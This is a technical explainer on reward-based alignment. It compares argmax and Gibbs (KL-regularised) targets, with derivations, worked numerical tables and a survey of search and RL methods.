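# Argmax and Gibbs targets in reward-based alignment: what search methods and KL-regularised reinforcement learning recover

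## Background: responses as a distribution, reward, and KL divergence

Reward-based alignment changes a language model's behaviour using a reward, a number that scores each response the model could give to a prompt. Given a model and a reward, one goal is to produce the highest-reward response every time, which is called the argmax target. Another is to draw a response at random from the model, with the odds shifted towards responses that score well. This is the Gibbs target, named after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. The argmax target looks sensible for a sum with one right answer, while the Gibbs target looks sensible for a bedtime story, where variety matters even if one story is the best. We need to decide which target to aim for and determine which one a given method reaches.

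Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, trace the contrast to whether a language model is viewed as a reinforcement learning policy, which is meant to choose the best action, or as a generative model, which is meant to capture a diverse range of samples. They argue that even with a perfect reward, generating only the top-scoring text would not be desirable. In a footnote they grant that translation and summarisation may be exceptions, because users there mostly want one good output, but they add that the full distribution is still useful for showing how uncertain the model is.

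### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, write it for a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

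$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. If a three-token response has next-token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. Every response ends with a special end-of-text token, so the probabilities of all responses, short and long, add up to one.

From here on, we mostly treat each response as a whole rather than token by token. Korbak and colleagues also discuss only full sequences, and rewards usually score a finished response rather than its separate tokens. We also fix one prompt, omit it from the notation, and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$.

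With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens, too many to write out the distribution or sum over it. We can still easily draw a response at random from the model and, with access to the model's probabilities, compute the probability of a given response. Much of the difficulty in reaching either target comes from being limited to little more than these two operations.

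The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the language model before the reward is applied. According to Lambert, it is most often an instruction-tuned model, meaning one already trained on example questions and answers, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. This earlier training determines which responses are likely at the outset. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model without instruction tuning may continue with more questions about capitals, whereas the tuned model answers Paris. The model being trained, commonly called the policy, $\pi$, usually starts as a copy of the reference model, which stays frozen.

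### Where the reward comes from

One source is human comparison. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, to predict those choices. The standard recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

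$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

A lead of one point means that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and moving it affects neither target. Doubling every reward also doubles the gaps between scores, which leaves the top response and therefore the argmax target unchanged but shifts the Gibbs target further towards high scores.

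The other main source of reward is an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the check runs the response against unit tests, and some set-ups give partial credit if only some tests pass.

Rubrics fall somewhere in between. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for medical, legal and financial questions, in which a second language model decides whether the response meets each criterion in the rubric. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Criteria that describe behaviour the rubric's writers want to discourage have negative weights. If the positive weights total 8, a response that meets only two criteria, with weights 5 and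 −2, gets a reward of (5 − 2)/8 = 3/8.

The mathematics of the two targets is the same for all of these. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the training objective has the same form for human-preference and verifiable rewards, and only the source of $r$ differs. With a right-or-wrong reward, many responses tie for the top score. The argmax target then puts all the probability on the tied responses, but the reward doesn't determine how to divide it among them.

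These numbers only estimate quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) distinguishes a "gold" reward, which encodes what people prefer but which nobody observes, from a proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons. Plesner and colleagues describe the same gap in their hierarchy of graders, where human annotators and language models only approximate the oracle at the top, which has the correct verdict on every criterion. Unit tests come closer in their narrow domain, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to test. In this report, "true reward" means what people care about, and "proxy reward" means any score that estimates it.

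Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the gap between proxy and true reward by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, which cannot be observed directly. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, its gold score first rose and later fell. Over-optimisation is the stage at which increasing the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Aouad and colleagues use the same method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because both studies use a model in place of the true reward, they are better evidence for the general pattern of over-optimisation than for its size with real users.

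### Four responses, and three ways to measure a distribution

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Better responses are less likely under the reference model, which is the situation that makes alignment useful.

Expected reward is the average reward over many draws, with each response weighted by its probability:

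$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

For the reference model this is 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. For four responses, the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, where the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The reference model's entropy is about 1.14 nats.

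The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a policy that always answers D, only one term of the sum is nonzero, and the divergence from the reference model is $1 \times \ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats.

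If the two distributions are swapped, the reference model's probabilities become the weights in the sum, and the term for A becomes $0.50 \times \ln(0.50/0)$, which is infinite because the policy never answers A. The first distribution always supplies the weights, so a response counts only as far as that distribution makes it likely. In the original order, which is the usual one for a training penalty, the divergence becomes large when the policy often gives responses that are very rare under the reference model. It increases much less when the policy stops giving a response. For example, if a policy never answers A and scales up the other three responses in proportion, the divergence is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

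Lambert notes that KL divergence is not formally a distance, partly because it is asymmetric, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". The usual order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is also practical to estimate. One can draw responses from the policy and average $\ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which requires only sampling responses and evaluating their log-probabilities, and both take little compute.

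### The two targets side by side

The argmax target puts all the probability on D. The Gibbs target multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward, and then rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\alpha r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{\alpha r(y')}$$

$\alpha$ sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities, and the normalising constant $Z$ makes them add up to one. With $\alpha = 1$, response D has weight $0.05 \times e^3 \approx 1.00$. The four weights total about 3.43, so D has probability 0.293.

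| | Reward | Reference model | Argmax target | Gibbs target, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.146 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.238 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.323 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.293 |
| Expected reward | | 0.75 | 3 | 1.76 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.14 | 0 | 1.35 |
| KL from the reference model (nats) | | 0 | 3.00 | 0.53 |

The argmax target has an expected reward of 3, the maximum, but no variety. The Gibbs target more than doubles the reference model's expected reward, with a KL divergence of about half a nat from that model. Its entropy is also higher than the reference model's, but only because the reweighting evens out a lopsided distribution in this example. A much larger $\alpha$ would concentrate it again. The most likely response under the Gibbs target is C, although D has the higher reward, because D has only a third of C's probability under the reference model.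 D overtakes C only once $\alpha$ exceeds $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

The exponential weighting gives the distribution that maximises expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Faria and Smith call this distribution the optimal aligned distribution, and other papers call it the tilted distribution or the Gibbs posterior. $Z$ is easy to compute here, but Faria and Smith note that it is intractable for a real model because it sums over every possible response.

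Throughout, $\alpha$ multiplies the reward in the exponent, and $\beta = 1/\alpha$ is the weight on the KL penalty in training. At $\alpha = 0$ the Gibbs target is the reference model. As $\alpha \to \infty$ it approaches the argmax target, restricted to responses the reference model can produce.

Notation varies between papers. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use $\alpha$ as it is used here, while Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, use $\beta$ for the penalty, as do Korbak and colleagues. But in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), $\beta$ multiplies the reward, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses $\eta$ for that multiplier.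 Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also multiply the reward by $\beta$, but use $\alpha$ for a temperature on the reference model. These differences can reverse the meaning of a statement about $\beta$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the distribution in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concentrates on the highest-reward responses, whereas in the paper by Wang and colleagues the reward drops out, leaving only the reference model.

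## The argmax target and the methods that pursue it

Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward any response can earn, and let $S^*$ be the set of responses that earn it:

$$r_{\max} = \max_y r(y), \qquad S^* = \{\, y : r(y) = r_{\max} \,\}$$

A model meets the argmax target if all its responses come from $S^*$. This assumes that a highest reward exists, which is always true if responses have a maximum length, because only finitely many responses are then possible. Without a length limit, a reward of one point per word would have no highest value, because adding a word would always increase it.

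### Why expected reward leads to the argmax target

Suppose we train a model to maximise expected reward and nothing else. Since the probabilities add up to one, the gap between the highest reward and the model's expected reward is

$$r_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl(r_{\max} - r(y)\bigr)$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so expected reward cannot exceed $r_{\max}$. It equals $r_{\max}$ only if every term is zero, meaning the model never gives a response outside $S^*$. The distributions that maximise expected reward are therefore exactly those that put all their probability on $S^*$.

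In the example with four responses, D alone has the highest reward, so the only optimal model answers D every time. Raising C's reward from 2 to 2.99 would not change this. A model that answered C one time in ten would then lose only 0.001 points on average, but it would still not be optimal. If C's reward rose to 3, always answering C, always answering D and any mixture of the two would all be optimal, with an expected reward of 3. The reference model makes C three times as likely as D, but the objective does not include the reference model, so it does not favour keeping that ratio.

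### The distribution-collapse argument

Korbak and colleagues use this result to argue against training language models on expected reward alone. In a game, the best action depends on the current state, but a model that produces a whole response as a single action has no changing state to respond to. Maximising expected reward therefore means finding the highest-reward response, and the optimal model produces only that response or others tied with it.

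Their final premise is that giving only the top response would be undesirable even with a perfect reward. They conclude that the objective is flawed, because it penalises probability on any other response until the model puts all its probability on the top one. The proof above supports the earlier steps, but the final premise is a value judgement. Some commenters on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the blog version of the paper, rejected that premise and argued that developers who want variety should include it in the reward.

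Korbak and colleagues also distinguish collapse from poor exploration, in which training settles for mediocre responses because it never samples the best ones. They point out that even if training sampled uniformly from all possible responses, the optimal model would still give only the one with the highest reward. Collapse also differs from having the wrong reward, because correcting the reward may change which response has the highest reward, but the optimal model will still give only that response. Both problems can make collapse worse. These distinctions hold for the optimum of the objective, but how close a training run gets to it depends on the algorithm and on when training stops.

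Their best-known illustration comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward of 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Before training, about one in 2,000 of the model's texts contained the word. They used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that samples texts and raises the probability of those that earn a reward, with no KL penalty. The trained model wrote a few words and then "Paris" over and over. Korbak writes in the blog version that it mentioned Paris as often as possible, "just in case", although a single mention would have earned the full reward.

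This example fits the argument less well than it appears to, because every text containing "Paris" ties for the highest reward. A model that wrote varied and sensible sentences about Paris would have been just as optimal. The objective did not favour repetition, but the training process happened to lead to it.

Another baseline in the same experiments illustrates this better. Its reward was GPT-2's original probability for the text if it contained the required word, and zero otherwise. Khalifa and colleagues note that typically only one text maximises this reward. Out of 10,000 samples, 3,770 were the same news sentence about President Trump withdrawing from the Paris climate accord, and thousands more were near-copies of it. When the required word was "Vampire", all 10,000 samples were the same passage from a trading card.

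### Highest reward and highest probability

The repeated sentence about the climate accord was fluent because the reward included GPT-2's probability for the text. Many search methods also combine reward with probability, and this changes which response ranks first. The table shows this for the four-response example, using natural logarithms.

| | Reward | Log-probability under the reference model | Log-probability + reward |
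|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | 1 | −1.20 | −0.20 |
| C | 2 | −1.90 | 0.10 |
| D | 3 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

A is the reference model's most probable response, or mode, and D has the highest reward. C has the highest combined score. It is also the mode of the Gibbs target at $\alpha = 1$, because the combined score is the logarithm of the Gibbs weight. A method that maximises the combined score would return C every time, whereas a sample from the Gibbs target is C only about 32% of the time. Adding log-probability to the reward therefore doesn't make a search method sample from the Gibbs target.

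Work on machine translation has shown that the mode can be a very poor output. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which builds a translation from left to right and keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring partial translations at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) compared beam search with an exact search for the most probable translation. Exact search is possible because each added token lowers the log-probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that scores below a complete one already found.

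The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English–German sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, while beam search with $k = 10$ scored 30.3. Beam search did well partly because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Larger beams find it more often, but their translations become too short and the BLEU score falls. Researchers call this drop the "beam search curse", and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists it among the limitations of standard beam search.

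Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on choosing the mode and less on the models. A translation model spreads its probability over so many translations that even the most probable one may have a tiny share. When they drew 1,000 samples for each held-out sentence, the distinct translations covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. Random samples also matched human translations in length and word use better than beam search outputs did. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should judge the whole distribution, but looks for the causes of bad modes and for ways to use mode-seeking methods despite them.

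The problem also depends on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) examined models that inflect words, for example by turning "walk" into "walked". The empty string was the mode only in extreme cases, such as models trained on fewer than 100 examples. An inflected word usually has one correct form, so the model's probability is probably less spread out.

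These results are not direct evidence against the argmax target, since any sensible reward would give an empty translation a low score. They also do not show that returning a single output is a mistake. Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which also returns one translation, chosen for its average similarity to other samples from the model. The results matter more for methods that add log-probability to the reward, because those methods can produce the same short outputs if the reward has too little weight.

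### Searching for a high-reward response

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the possible responses to a prompt as a tree, with the prompt as the root and the complete responses as the leaves. Each branch adds text. There are too many leaves for any method to visit them all.

Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search, which abandons weak partial translations, does not work for rewards in general. A reward can jump at the last token, for instance when a solution ends with the right answer, so a response that starts weakly can still score highly. With a pass-or-fail check, a search can stop at the first response that passes, because no reward is higher, but a learned reward model provides no such stopping point.

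Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, adapted beam search to rewards. They score a response by its log-probability under a small tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned version. If the tuned model matched the Gibbs target for some reward, this difference would equal $\alpha r(y) - \ln Z$ and would rank complete responses in the same order as the reward. At each step, a large model writes $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each of $W$ partial responses, and the search keeps the $W$ best of the resulting $WK$. Once all the responses it keeps are complete, the search returns the one with the highest score. With $W = 1$ and no limit on $L$, the procedure becomes best-of-n.

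The large model's probabilities don't enter the score, but they still affect the result because the method samples every candidate from that model. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an implicit limit on KL divergence and warn that stronger steering can lead to over-optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, their method raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%.

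Other methods include probability directly in the score. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) chooses one token at a time. For each of the model's $k$ most likely next tokens, it adds the model's output for that token to $w$ times the reward of the text so far, including that token, and keeps the token with the highest total. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, this raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but the average reward eventually fell as $w$ kept increasing.

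Khanov and colleagues suggest that reward falls because a large $w$ favours short-term rewards. A token can improve the partial text's score and still lead to a worse complete response. An exact search for the complete response with the highest log-probability plus $w$ times reward could not produce this fall, because increasing $w$ can never lower the reward of the response it chooses. Over-optimisation doesn't explain the fall either, since the same reward model was used to guide the search and measure the result.

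Monte Carlo tree search looks further ahead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to language models trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO also trains a value model, which estimates the return that a partial response will eventually earn. Before choosing each token, their method runs a series of simulations. Each one moves down the tree from the current text, and at each node $s$ it follows the token $a$ that maximises

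$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated return after adding the token, $p$ is the trained model's probability for it, and $c$ is a constant. $N$ counts visits to a node, and $s'$ is the node that the token leads to. The second term directs simulations towards likely tokens that earlier simulations have seldom tried. At an unexplored node, the method adds the $k$ most likely next tokens to the tree and uses the value model's estimate to update $Q$ along the path. After the last simulation, it chooses the next token according to the visit counts.

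Liu and colleagues describe the goal as finding high-reward outputs, but $Q$ includes the KL penalty from PPO training, so the search aims for a high value of reward minus that penalty. When the task was to continue a text with a given sentiment, the search raised the success rate over ordinary sampling from the same model by 34 percentage points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative. Using the value model to pick the best of 50 samples improved the success rate little or not at all.

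Policy optimisation without a KL penalty pursues the argmax target by changing the model. Its objective is only expected reward, so the proof applies directly. However, algorithms such as REINFORCE learn only from the responses they sample, so, like the search methods, they examine a tiny part of the tree.

### Expected maximum reward within a budget

Recent work sets a more modest goal, the best response that a search can expect to find with limited computation. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, judge a search algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ with budget $N$ by

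$$V_N(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_{\text{out}}} r(y)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{out}}$ is the set of complete responses that the algorithm generates.

*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. Training usually maximises average reward, but a deployed system may generate many responses and keep only the best. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 2, while another earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, but if users keep the best of four responses, the second averages about 2.81 and the first still gets 2.

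With no other constraint, both objectives lead to the argmax target. The expected maximum reaches $r_{\max}$ only if at least one draw is certain to come from $S^*$, and because the draws are independent, every draw must then come from $S^*$. The two objectives differ in how they rank models that do not reach $r_{\max}$. Training directly for the best of $N$ would take about $N$ responses per prompt, which is often impractical, so the paper looks for a training signal that needs fewer.

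The difference between average and maximum reward also matters when a search decides which partial response to continue. Li and colleagues generate several 100-token openings, complete each one several times, and fit a Gaussian curve to the top of each opening's reward distribution. They use the curve to predict the best reward each opening would produce with a larger budget, then spend the remaining computation on the most promising one. Because a Gaussian has no upper limit but responses of bounded length have a highest possible reward, these predictions must eventually become too high as the budget grows.

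On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a one-billion-parameter Llama model got a total reward of 120.2 with this method and 92.9 with best-of-n, both with a budget of 1,000. The gap was smaller for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which got 256.0 and 247.1. In a separate comparison with the Llama model and a budget of 500, choosing openings by their predicted maximum gave 91.2, and choosing them by their average gave 61.5.

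These totals are reward-model scores, so they show that the search found higher-scoring responses but not how many more problems it solved. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* instead measures a search by the expected task utility of its final output at each budget, where utility could be whether the answer is correct.

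## The Gibbs target and why KL-regularised RL is maximised by it

Maximising expected reward alone leads to the argmax target. KL-regularised reinforcement learning subtracts a KL penalty from the expected reward, so a policy $\pi$ has the score

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $1/\alpha$ is the penalty weight $\beta$. Exactly one distribution maximises this score, and it is the Gibbs target.

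### The derivation

We first write both terms as sums over responses and take out the factor $1/\alpha$:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ \alpha r(y) - \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Since $\alpha r(y)$ is the logarithm of $e^{\alpha r(y)}$, the bracket is a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\alpha r(y)}}{\pi(y)}$$

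The numerator is the Gibbs weight before rescaling, which equals $Z\,\pi_\alpha(y)$. The probabilities $\pi(y)$ add up to one, so $\ln Z$ comes out of the sum:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln Z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\alpha)$$

The first term depends on the reference model, the reward and $\alpha$, but not on $\pi$, so changing $\pi$ raises $J$ only if it reduces the divergence from the Gibbs target.

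That divergence is never negative. For any positive number $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Summing over the responses that $\pi$ can give,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\alpha) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi_\alpha(y)}{\pi(y)} \le \sum_y \pi(y) \left( \frac{\pi_\alpha(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1 \right) \le 0$$

Equality requires $\pi(y) = \pi_\alpha(y)$ for every response. The highest possible score is $\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln Z$, and only the Gibbs target reaches it.

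*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* reaches the same answer with calculus, and its proof helps to explain the exponential. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives a condition that holds for every response at the optimum:

$$r(y) - \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \text{constant}$$

The left side is a response's reward minus its share of the penalty. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise $J$. Solving the condition for $\pi(y)$ turns the logarithm into an exponential.

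In the four-response example with $\alpha = 1$, $\ln Z = \ln 3.428 \approx 1.232$, which matches the Gibbs target's expected reward of 1.763 minus its KL divergence of 0.531 nats. The reward minus the penalty also has this value for each response. For D, it is $3 - \ln(0.293/0.05) \approx 1.232$, and for A, it is $0 - \ln(0.146/0.50)$, also about 1.232. The table compares other policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from the reference model | Score J, α = 1 | KL from the Gibbs target |
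|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.482 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.500 | 0.311 | 1.189 | 0.043 |
| Gibbs target | 1.763 | 0.531 | 1.232 | 0 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 1.897 | 0.103 | 1.129 |
| Always D | 3.000 | 2.996 | 0.004 | 1.228 |

The last two columns add up to 1.232 in every row, as the derivation requires. Always answering D gets the highest reward in the table but the lowest score, because the penalty cancels almost all of the reward.

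### What the proof assumes

The Gibbs target exists only if $Z$ is finite. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that $Z$ is always finite when there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper bound. Otherwise, it can be infinite.

The proof also allows $\pi$ to be any distribution over responses, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, state the usual assumption that the model is flexible enough to reach the best distribution for each prompt separately. Without that assumption, the formula for $J$ still holds, but its maximum changes. The target of training is then the distribution with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\alpha)$ among those the network can represent, and several may tie.

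Finally, the penalty must be the KL divergence with the policy as its first argument, computed over whole responses, because a different kind of penalty generally leads to a different optimum. Researchers call this order the reverse KL and the opposite order the forward KL. Summing the policy's per-token divergences along its own responses gives the same expected penalty. With the reverse KL, the Gibbs target gives zero probability to any response that the reference model gives zero probability, because the penalty would otherwise be infinite.

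### From the reference model to the argmax target

As $\alpha$ grows, the Gibbs target in the example moves from the reference model to always answering D.

| α | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
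| 2 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 2.98 | 2.87 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At $\alpha = 0$ every factor $e^{\alpha r(y)}$ equals one and $Z = 1$, so the target is the reference model. For the other limit, divide the top and bottom of the Gibbs formula by $e^{\alpha r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among responses the reference model can produce:

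$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-\alpha (r_{\max} - r(y))}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{-\alpha (r_{\max} - r(y'))}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the exponential shrinks to zero for every response below the top reward and stays at one for responses in the top-scoring set $S^*$. The limit is

$$\pi_\infty(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S^*)} \quad \text{for } y \in S^*$$

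and zero elsewhere. This is the reference model conditioned on giving a top-scoring response.

The limit divides probability among tied responses in the same ratio as the reference model. If C and D both had a reward of 3, C would get a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25, because the reference model favours C three to one. Of all mixtures of the two, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(S^*) = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats. With a pass-or-fail reward, the limit is the reference model with every failing response removed. In the earlier "Paris" experiment, it would have been GPT-2's ordinary range of texts that mention Paris, without the repetition.

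The rarer the best response is under the reference model, the larger $\alpha$ must be to get near this limit. Suppose the reference model gives the best response a probability of one in a million, and every other response scores one point less. The best response then reaches a probability of one half only when $\alpha$ is about $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. At $\alpha = 5$, which was enough to get close to the argmax target in the four-response example, its probability would be only about 0.00015.

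Between the limits, expected reward rises steadily. Differentiating $\ln Z$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives the expected reward under $\pi_\alpha$, and differentiating again gives the variance of the reward:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \alpha\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}(r)$$

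Unless all responses have the same reward, both expected reward and KL divergence increase with $\alpha$. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. For small $\alpha$, expected reward rises by about $\alpha \sigma^2$ and the divergence is about $\alpha^2 \sigma^2 / 2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \approx \sigma \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

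At $\alpha = 0.5$ in the example, this predicts a gain of 0.44, and the actual gain is 0.47.

Korbak and colleagues say that their account does not yet explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, expected reward during training grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Gibbs targets follow this pattern when $\alpha$ is small, and follow it exactly at every $\alpha$ if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed. This explains the result at most partly, because a model partway through training need not be a Gibbs target.

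### The most reward for a given KL divergence

A developer can set a limit, $\Delta$, on the KL divergence instead of choosing a penalty weight, and maximise expected reward within that limit. Yang and colleagues show in their first lemma that the solution is again a Gibbs target, with $\alpha$ chosen so that the KL divergence equals $\Delta$. They prove this with a Lagrange multiplier, but it also follows from the formula for $J$.

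The divergence of $\pi_\alpha$ from the reference model rises continuously from zero towards $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(S^*)$. For any positive budget $\Delta$ below that value, exactly one $\alpha$ gives a divergence of $\Delta$. A larger budget no longer constrains the policy, which can draw all its answers from $S^*$ without exceeding it. In the example, the threshold is about 3 nats.

Take the $\alpha$ that matches the budget. Applying the formula for $J$ to the Gibbs target and to any other policy $\pi$, then subtracting, gives

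$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \frac{1}{\alpha} \bigl[ \Delta - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \bigr] + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\alpha)$$

If $\pi$ stays within the budget, both terms on the right are nonnegative. So no such policy can beat the Gibbs target, and a policy can match it only if the two distributions are the same.

The equation also implies that, among all policies with the same expected reward, the Gibbs target has the smallest divergence from the reference model. For example, a system could answer D about 45% of the time and otherwise sample from the reference model. Its expected reward would be 1.763, the same as the Gibbs target's at $\alpha = 1$, but its divergence would be 0.77 nats instead of 0.53.

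A second lemma from Yang and colleagues concerns policies that come close to the best reward. Suppose $\pi$ stays within the budget and its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the optimum. Rearranging the equation gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\alpha) \le \alpha \varepsilon$$

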